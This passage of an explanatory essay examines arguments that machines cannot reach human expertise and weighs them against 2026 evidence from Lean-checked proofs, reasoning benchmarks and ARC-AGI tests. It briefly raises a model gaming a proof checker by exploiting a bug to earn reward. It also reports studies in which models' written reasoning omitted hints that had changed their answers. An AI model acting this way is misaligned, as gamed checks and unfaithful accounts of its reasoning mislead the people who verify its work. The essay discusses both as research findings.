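4. So computers cannot become experts in the way people do.

The rule about dengue would need endless exceptions, such as one for a traveller who never left the ship and another for one who had already had the rash for a month. A physician notices the exception that matters without going through the rest. Researchers call the difficulty of listing every exception the *qualification problem*, and Russell and Norvig concede Dreyfus's point that it defeats programs built on logical rules. But they object that he criticised one way of programming computers and wrote as if his criticism applied to all of them. They suggest that an accurate title for his book would have been *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do*.

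Russell and Norvig also object that Dreyfus didn't explain how experts find the right answer. He wrote that the right move just pops into a grandmaster's head, but not how it gets there. They quote Daniel Dennett's comparison with a philosopher who explains a magic trick by saying that the magician doesn't really saw the lady in half, but who, when asked how the trick works, says that isn't his department.

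Trained networks make the first premise false, since nobody writes their rules. Dreyfus saw this early, and in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) he and his brother Stuart argued that networks fit their account of skill much better. In that account, a beginner follows rules and an expert, after long experience, responds directly to the whole situation. They expected networks to produce some intelligent behaviour. They saw no obvious theoretical reason why a network should not master chess, where bodily needs and social customs hardly matter, and thought artificial expertise possible, though not certain, in other isolated domains. They were still pessimistic about achieving general intelligence, even within the following century.

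Dreyfus and Dreyfus's new worry was that a network may generalise wrongly, because any set of examples fits many patterns. They illustrated this with a legend from the early days of the field, in which the US army trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did very well, even on photographs it had not seen before, but failed completely on a fresh set that the researchers took later. All the original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all the others on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that a network will share people's sense of a reasonable generalisation only if it also shares the brain's size, structure, starting connections and upbringing.

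That last step is too strong. The tank story (if it happened) shows that a network can learn the wrong pattern, but photographing the tanks in all weathers would have fixed the problem. Dreyfus and Dreyfus proposed another solution, which was to give the network something like a student's grasp of a subject's concepts before letting it learn from cases. They thought nobody had any idea how to do this. Language models have since gone some way towards it, because they learn many of the concepts people use from human writing before they practise on problems. Researchers can test whether this gives them a reliable sense of relevance. Dreyfus's argument is a good reason to run those tests on unfamiliar cases, but it no longer justifies certainty about the result.

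### A proof that learning is intractable

The other arguments here are philosophical, but six cognitive scientists and computer scientists claim to have a mathematical proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, and therefore that some program would behave like a person. They claim that finding this program by machine learning is "possible in principle but provably infeasible", because the search would take too long.

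They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her data are free of errors and consist of pairs, each made up of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it. She draws as many pairs as she likes from a distribution *D*, which captures what people do in different situations. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

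Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all behaviours the program could choose from, *B*ₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the longest description of a situation. The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like, and the fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking at random. The margin ε(*n*) can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed power *d*. Dr. Ingenia's chance of finding such a program can also be small, under the same condition. This is a very low bar. If five behaviours in a hundred would be human-like, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and a program that reached 6% could pass.

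The proof works by *reduction*, which means showing that anyone who could solve one problem could use the solution to solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies a stream of examples, each consisting of a string of bits and a one-bit answer, and a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always predicts the answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. The argument then runs:

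1. To build a human-like machine by learning is to solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Any method that solved her problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. One would feed it the examples and see whether it found a program that beat a coin.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance is *NP-hard*, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.
4. So no practical method can build a human-like machine by learning.

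Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none. With known methods, the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If a method takes *n*³ steps for a problem of size *n*, a problem of size 100 takes a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same computer needs about 40 trillion years. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of it.

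Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the second premise. In the informal part of the argument, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, *D* can be almost any distribution, as long as a computer can sample from it in a reasonable time. The reduction depends on this freedom because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance could come from anywhere. But a method that learned human behaviour would not have to learn every other such distribution. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and most strings of letters are not sentences anyone would write.

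Guerzhoy shows how serious this problem is by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. Every line of the mathematics stays the same. The proof would then establish that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but neural networks have been doing it since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than a certain average, which is trivial.

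Van Rooij and colleagues proved that some things, such as the output of a good cryptographic code, are infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Their proof does not establish that human behaviour is one of those things. One could try to repair it by assuming that people can carry out any procedure, including cryptographic ones, but Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, a learner that sees the working has a much easier task than one that sees only the result. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is feasible to learn. It might be infeasible for some other reason, but anyone who wanted to prove that would first have to define human behaviour mathematically.

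A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument from evolution. Natural processes on Earth produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is computationally intractable, then either the standard belief about NP-hard problems is wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a reasonable argument against intractability in principle, but it gives engineers little reassurance, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with.

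Finding the program and running it are separate problems. Cognitive scientists generally assume that human abilities must be feasible to compute, because people have finite brains and answer in seconds. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls this the "Tractable Cognition thesis" and cites van Rooij as one source for it. If the thesis is true, Shannon's worry about slowness applies to simulating the brain's physics particle by particle and to searching for a suitable program, but not necessarily to running that program.

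### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Shannon's other proviso was that people must be able to describe what they want to imitate. The philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author Jobst Landgrebe believe that they never will, and they argued this in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and answer some objections:

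1. A computer can only run mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a *complex system*, one that evolves, never settles into equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

Their formal case for the third premise rests on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, in which the average across a crowd is a very poor guide to one person's prospects. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Averaged over a large crowd, wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss turn $100 into $90, so in the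 long run almost every gambler loses about 5% a round and heads towards ruin.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that constant change in the world and in people also undermines machine learning. A network that does well on its training examples is statistically guaranteed to do well on new ones only if they come from the same distribution, so in their view the guarantee never applies. The *universal approximation theorem* proves that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. They object that the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate.

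They are strict materialists and don't dispute that a computer could simulate a brain given the right equations and starting conditions, but they think no one could get them. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Some neuroscientists share this pessimism. *Identifying and investigating emergent behaviour in neural systems* describes "practical pessimism", the view that the working of the brain follows in principle from its parts, but that the calculation is too large to do or the parts are too hard to observe.

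All this is a plausible argument against copying a particular brain, but a much weaker one against building a machine expert. A physician's thoughts on a given afternoon may be impossible to model, but a machine doesn't need to predict them to treat her patients. It needs a good enough model of illness, and physicians themselves manage with a very partial one.

The argument from ergodicity also moves from the absence of a guarantee to the certainty of failure. Physicians have no statistical guarantee about future patients either, yet they often cope with diseases that are new to them. Landgrebe and Smith accept this. They say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. But then a finite physical system, shaped entirely by its past, can cope with a non-ergodic world, and they would need a further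 reason why no artificial system could do the same. Their reason, that nobody can write down the model, has less force against systems that learn things nobody wrote down. They answer that trained models are partial too and will fail on sequences of words absent from their training material, a prediction that can be tested.

Landgrebe and Smith spend much of their paper on flaws in such tests, but they write that a bad test of ability is not evidence that the ability is missing.

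### Meaning, bodies and other people

The most common doubts now are about language models. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text has access to the form of language but not to its meaning, which they take to be a relation between words and something outside language. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands, learns the patterns in two castaways' messages, and begins to reply in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other castaway writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what she can make out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

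Guerzhoy separates two claims here. The first is that training on form cannot *in principle* lead to a grasp of meaning. This claim holds if "meaning" requires contact with the world by definition, but it then resembles Searle's, and a system could lack meaning in this sense and still give useful answers. The second claim is about performance. Bender and Koller showed that GPT-2, a language model of the time, could not complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and they predicted that no pure language model could. GPT-3 came out the same year and could do it. Other researchers later trained quite small models to do arithmetic. Text evidently carries more information about the world than Bender and Koller had supposed, perhaps because people wrote it while living in the world.

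In 2021 Bender and others called language models "stochastic parrots", which stitch together bits of language according to how often they occur together. Guerzhoy reads this as a comparison with *n-gram* models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model cannot add numbers of arbitrary length, because the digits it needs may be too far back. But modern language models are not n-gram models, and showing that they share this limit would take a separate argument. Bender and Koller also left open the possibility that a system could acquire meaning if it learned from images as well as text, or from computer code together with its results, and many current models learn from both.

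The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts more broadly that anyone can separate intelligence from the rest of human life and reproduce it on its own, since people's thinking is closely connected with their bodies, their emotions and their dealings with one another. Her view is close to Dreyfus's, and there is a good deal of evidence that human thinking works this way. It doesn't follow that a machine must acquire its abilities the same way. Turing thought the question of whether machines can think involved much the same confusion, and Russell and Norvig compare it with asking whether machines can fly or swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly and that submarines don't swim, but the choice of word makes no difference to what either can do.

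Mitchell's objection is most persuasive for work that depends on information nobody has written down. The neonatal nurses Kahneman and Klein describe relied on cues that were missing from the medical literature, so a model trained on that literature could not have learned them. It might have learned them from video of the infants and their later test results, if a hospital had recorded both. It would be harder to record what a psychiatrist learns from a patient's silence, or what makes the patient willing to talk to her. A machine might need a body, or at least a long acquaintance with the patient, to do that part of the job. But this would be an argument for building a different kind of machine, and it does not apply to the work that people already do through a screen.

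### What kind of limit is left

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. As far as anyone knows, people can't do this either, so the proof doesn't show that experts have an ability that machines must lack.

Guerzhoy sorts the sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they would impose. A task might not be a computation at all, might be impossible to compute, or might take far too long to compute. A given type of network might be unable to represent the solution. Or the solution might exist and run quickly, but be impossible to learn from any realistic amount of data. He found that surprisingly many arguments come down to this last claim, even when their proponents present them as grander claims. Landgrebe and Smith's case against trained networks mostly rests on it too, since they agree that networks could represent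 what is needed but deny that training will find it.

A limit on learning could be severe and last a long time. It would depend on how much of a skill people have recorded, how quickly mistakes are discovered and how good the training methods are, and would shift as these change. It would probably be stricter for psychiatry than for radiology. No theorem establishes where the limit lies. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with a human command of language, they will do so before anyone proves it possible.

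## Do today's systems reason?

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network runs through the same number of layers for every token, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to output one. A problem with twenty steps, each depending on the last, may need more computation than that. But each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can write down the result of one step and use it in the next, much as a person does long multiplication on paper.

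In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed Google's PaLM model a few sample problems before each question from a set of school word problems. PaLM solved 18% of the questions when the samples gave only the answers, and 57% when they included the working.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

A model that copies people's written solutions learns little about false starts, because people usually leave those out. Since late 2024 developers have relied more on reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Slightly simplified, one round goes like this:

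1. The training program picks a problem with a known answer, such as a question from a mathematics competition.
2. The model writes 16 separate attempts, each with its own working.
3. A checker gives an attempt one point if the final answer is right and none if it is wrong. Suppose four are right, so that the average is 0.25.
4. The program subtracts the average from each score, which leaves 0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones.
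5. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

If all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so training needs problems that the model can sometimes solve. Although the checker scores only the final answer, DeepSeek's model began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps as training went on, presumably because attempts that did so were right more often. Its score on a hard American school competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

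A trained model can also use more computation on a harder problem. It can write a longer chain of steps, or attempt the problem many times and give the most common answer. The second method raised the score of DeepSeek's model to 87% on the same competition. A company with enough money can run thousands of copies at once. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, citing the Guardian, reports that one OpenAI effort in September 2026 cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems.

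### What a proof checker establishes

Models also use tools, and in mathematics the most important is a proof checker called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language. A large part of the software translates them into a very long series of elementary steps, and a small part, the *kernel*, checks each step against the rules of logic. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* compares the kernel to an auditor, who must check that the accounts balance but needn't understand the business.

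In 1998, the mathematicians Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and would only say they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales completed a computer-checked version in 2014. His *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics.

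Checking proofs with Lean suits language models well, because a model that is wrong nine times out of ten can still produce a sound proof if Lean rejects the bad attempts and the model keeps trying.

But "checked in Lean" means less than it seems to. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains why in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog, Xena. Xataka summarises the four questions he would ask: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

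The first question needs human judgment. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, so a carelessly written theorem can be true for a reason its author never intended. The last question is a real worry too, because Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing a check however it does so. Mathematicians guard against this by running a proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Even after all four checks, it can be unclear who had the ideas and whether anybody understands them.

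### The mathematical results of 2026

Until recently, the main evidence was scores on problems with known answers. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of research-level problems written by mathematicians. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so problems nobody has solved are a cleaner test.

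The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. According to the history of Lean published by the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it, Google DeepMind announced autonomous proofs of nine Erdős problems in May 2026. A 1.2-million-line proof, made with human help, followed in July. It addressed his much better-known question of how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős's problems vary enormously in difficulty, and some had received little attention, so a count of solved problems is hard to interpret.

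The Navier–Stokes problem had received plenty of attention. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Roughly, it asks whether the equations for fluid flow allow a smooth flow to break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI said in September that its models had solved it. The proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean and passed checkers that members of the Lean community had built themselves, de Moura told Superinteressante in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

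Mathematicians still disagree about whether OpenAI's theorem answers the original question. Hales lists it as "Navier-Stokes forced blowup", meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. One version of the official problem allows such a force, but the case without one is more natural. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November.

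Credit for the proof is also disputed. OpenAI said it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Buckmaster, one of the rivals, says OpenAI reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge had been following with the help of AI tools. Some people accuse the company of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with those tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. The dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but if the accusation were true, the proof would be weaker evidence that a machine can find its own way to a result.

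In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers together. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code. But having Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on Mastodon, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and says that in around 38 cases the paper's main theorem doesn't even appear in the code. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard still considers that impressive, and notes that OpenAI never claimed the code did more. When he wrote in November, nobody had applied his tests systematically to the whole collection.

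### The Riemann hypothesis

The most important claim came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their average distribution. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula estimates about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for primes up to *x* never grows much faster than √*x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is a million.

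The claim was Alpöge's own. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Anthropic declined to comment. In August the company had said it didn't expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. A day later, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in it. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their statement, which goes through Buzzard's four questions. Alpöge could not have worded the hypothesis to suit himself, because Mathlib already contained a formal version, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's version of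 the hypothesis. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology kept a public log of further checks. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, an independent rebuild on an isolated machine exactly reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof. Outsiders have probably checked few, if any, other mathematical results so thoroughly within days. The communities certified only the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a more general version.

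Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that no human understood the proof yet. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered all the mathematics around it. thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which should make it easier to study. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

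It is harder to establish how much of the reasoning was Claude's. Alpöge writes that he chose the direction, in a note that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found a matching situation in the real problem. From then on, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His main example is a step that chains together mathematical transformations. For a sum of length *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge expects to astonish other mathematicians.

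This account of about six weeks' work comes from one participant, an employee of the company that makes the model. He was also an expert and used an internal version of Claude. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* rightly cautions that nobody should expect the public version to produce such a proof on request. Still, a large part of the argument evidently came from the machine, since the human author says he can't yet follow all of it.

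### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known experiment on the other side comes from an older paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

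To free the largest disk, the player must first move the *n* − 1 disks above it to the spare peg. She then moves the largest disk once, and moves the other *n* − 1 back on top of it. So if *M*(*n*) is the number of moves needed,

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1

Since *M*(1) = 1, this gives *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1, which is 7 moves for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved small towers, but their accuracy fell to almost zero by around ten disks. Near that point they wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems and had reached a fundamental barrier.

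Some of the failures came from the test's design. The models had to list every move but could write only about 64,000 tokens. If a move takes ten tokens, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000. Fifteen disks need about 330,000, or five times the limit, so even a model that could apply the procedure without error would have scored zero.

Alex Lawsen objected along these lines in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which also lists Claude as an author. When he asked models for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, they wrote one correctly. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so Apple had marked the models down for failing to solve them. Lawsen later said that he had written the paper partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but he was right about the river puzzles. His test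 with the program is less persuasive, because writing that program is a standard textbook exercise and a model could have memorised the answer.

Output limits don't explain the failures at ten disks either, because a full solution takes only about 10,000 tokens. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) let models work through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and they still went wrong at around eight disks. But the models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed.

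A small, constant error rate could account for much of this. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will finish eight disks (255 moves) in 77% of attempts, ten disks in 36% and twelve disks in 2%. On a graph of accuracy against disks, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single moves and had copies of a small model vote on each one. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The researchers had supplied the strategy and split up the task themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about planning. But it undermines the idea that language models can't, in principle, complete long chains of dependent steps.

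### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The models Apple tested are now old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer ones for Google DeepMind on 544 elementary questions. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on each of four runs, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16.

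On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When one success in four tries was enough, they passed every family. But on the strict measure they passed only 85.8% of families on average, and the best model passed 92.4%.

High accuracy is much less impressive when every answer has to be right. If a model is right 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row is

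0.995¹⁶ ≈ 0.92

So it fails about one time in thirteen. If each answer has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of getting every answer right falls to 72%. The five best models did better than that, so their errors were not independent and tended to fall in the same families. Users could avoid some of these errors by learning which kinds of question cause them. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer would help less than it does with random errors, because the model may well give the wrong answer more than once on those questions.

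The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions from one that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd. The exam also mostly tests visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and where extra reasoning helped far less than on text and symbols. A model that miscounts mugs has made a mistake before any reasoning begins. Such mistakes would still matter in radiology, because misreading a scan makes every later step unreliable.

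### Pattern matching or reasoning?

People who say that language models only match patterns usually mean one of two things. They may mean that a model finds a stored answer to a similar question and adapts it. One way to test this is to give the model a problem that nobody has solved. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against this claim. Alpöge's argument builds on older work, as he says, but the model could not have stored a proof, because mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years without finding one.

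Or they may mean that a model has learned patterns of *inference*, such as which kind of step tends to help in which kind of problem, and applies them one after another. That may well be true, but chess masters do much the same. If any success would count as pattern matching, the claim doesn't predict anything.

A more useful test is whether changing one of the steps changes the conclusion, as it should if the conclusion depends on them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting a model's working short or inserting a mistake, then asking for the answer. On some tasks the answer often changed, but on others it rarely did. Where it rarely changed, the written steps contributed little to the answer, though the network may have reached it by other steps that nobody could see.

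Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to questions and looked for cases where a hint had changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its working only about a quarter of the time. Both experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and similar tests on the systems of late 2026 would be more useful than further argument about the word "reasoning".

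A formal proof passes the test of dependence by design, because if someone deletes a lemma, the proof checker Lean rejects every later step that uses it. So in mathematics the systems of 2026 do reason, in the sense that they produce long chains of dependent steps that hold. Whether they also understand what they are doing, as Searle would ask, is a separate question. But Lean caught their mistakes along the way, and most expert work has no such checker. Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, because this kind of skill may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding.

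## Can today's systems handle problems unlike those they were trained on?

A model could be very good at mathematics and poor at planning a wedding simply because developers train models on enormous numbers of mathematical problems and very few examples of wedding planning. To find out whether a model generalises, researchers need to test it on problems that its training did not prepare it for.

Keeping test questions secret does not ensure that a test measures generalisation. A student who has worked through twenty years of past papers may do well in an exam she has never seen, because the questions come in only a few kinds. Similarly, a model may have practised on millions of similar questions, so a high score on new ones may show only that its training was broad. A system that had stored the answer to every possible question would get full marks without generalising at all.

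### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a single task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems reach the same standard, the one that knew less about the task beforehand and needed less practice is more intelligent by this measure.

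His full formula is long, but a simplified version is

*I* = average over many tasks of (*S* × *G*) / (*P* + *E*)

*S* is the skill the system reaches, and *G* is how much the problems differ from those it practised on. *P* is the relevant knowledge it started with, and *E* is the information it gained from practice. Suppose two systems play an unfamiliar card game equally well, and both began with 100 units of relevant knowledge. The first gained 100 more units from practice, while the second needed 9,900. The denominator, *P* + *E*, is 200 for the first and 10,000 for the second, so the first scores fifty times as high on this task.

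Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest program that would do a certain job, and there is no general method for finding that program. So he designed a test meant to keep *P* and *E* small for everyone.

### Puzzles on a grid

The test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be that blocks fall to the bottom, or that everything except the largest shape disappears. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has two attempts at producing the second. Every puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles require only knowledge that most children have by the age of four, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. *ARC Prize 2025*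 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Machines did badly for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without first working through the steps also did poorly. In 2024 the best competition score reached 53.5%, mainly because teams trained a network further on each puzzle's examples before it answered. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, also made rapid progress around the same time.

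ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same grids, but a puzzle may combine several rules, and people take about five minutes on each instead of 30 seconds. The best competition entry that year scored 24%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, or 54% with extra software that made it repeatedly check and revise its answers. By spring 2026 the leading models were passing the older tests easily, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

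### Games without instructions

Chollet and Mike Knoop had by then founded a non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation, to run the tests. In March 2026 it released a third test, described in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of 135 simple video games, or *environments*, in which the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

In the environment ls20, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and no text. She presses a key and a small block moves, so she concludes that she controls it. Walls stop it. She notices a symbol in the corner of the screen and a similar one, turned a different way, inside a box in the maze. When the block crosses a certain tile, the symbol in the corner rotates. She crosses the tile until the two symbols match, then moves the block into the box to complete the level. A bar shrinks with every move, and if it runs out she loses one of three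 lives. Later levels add more things to match, so she has to combine what she learned earlier.

The first level of each environment is meant to be easy. Random key presses would solve that level in ls20 about once in 355 attempts. For other levels, the Foundation wanted random key presses to succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts. It also checked that the environments differed from one another, treating two as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go".

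A player scores more for completing a level in fewer moves. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of moves the machine made, its score for that level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

So a machine that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. The square makes blind trial and error almost worthless. (The accompanying text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, although the formula as printed allows 132%. A whole environment cannot score more than 100% in either case.)

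Later levels count for more. In an environment with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose a machine matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many moves as the baseline on the third and never finishes the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, so its environment score is (1 + 2 + 0.75)/15, or 25%.

To set the baseline, the Foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions, and the Foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the standard at launch was stricter, based on the second-best of the ten players. Anthropic's Claude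 Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% under the original rules and 0.50% under the revised ones.

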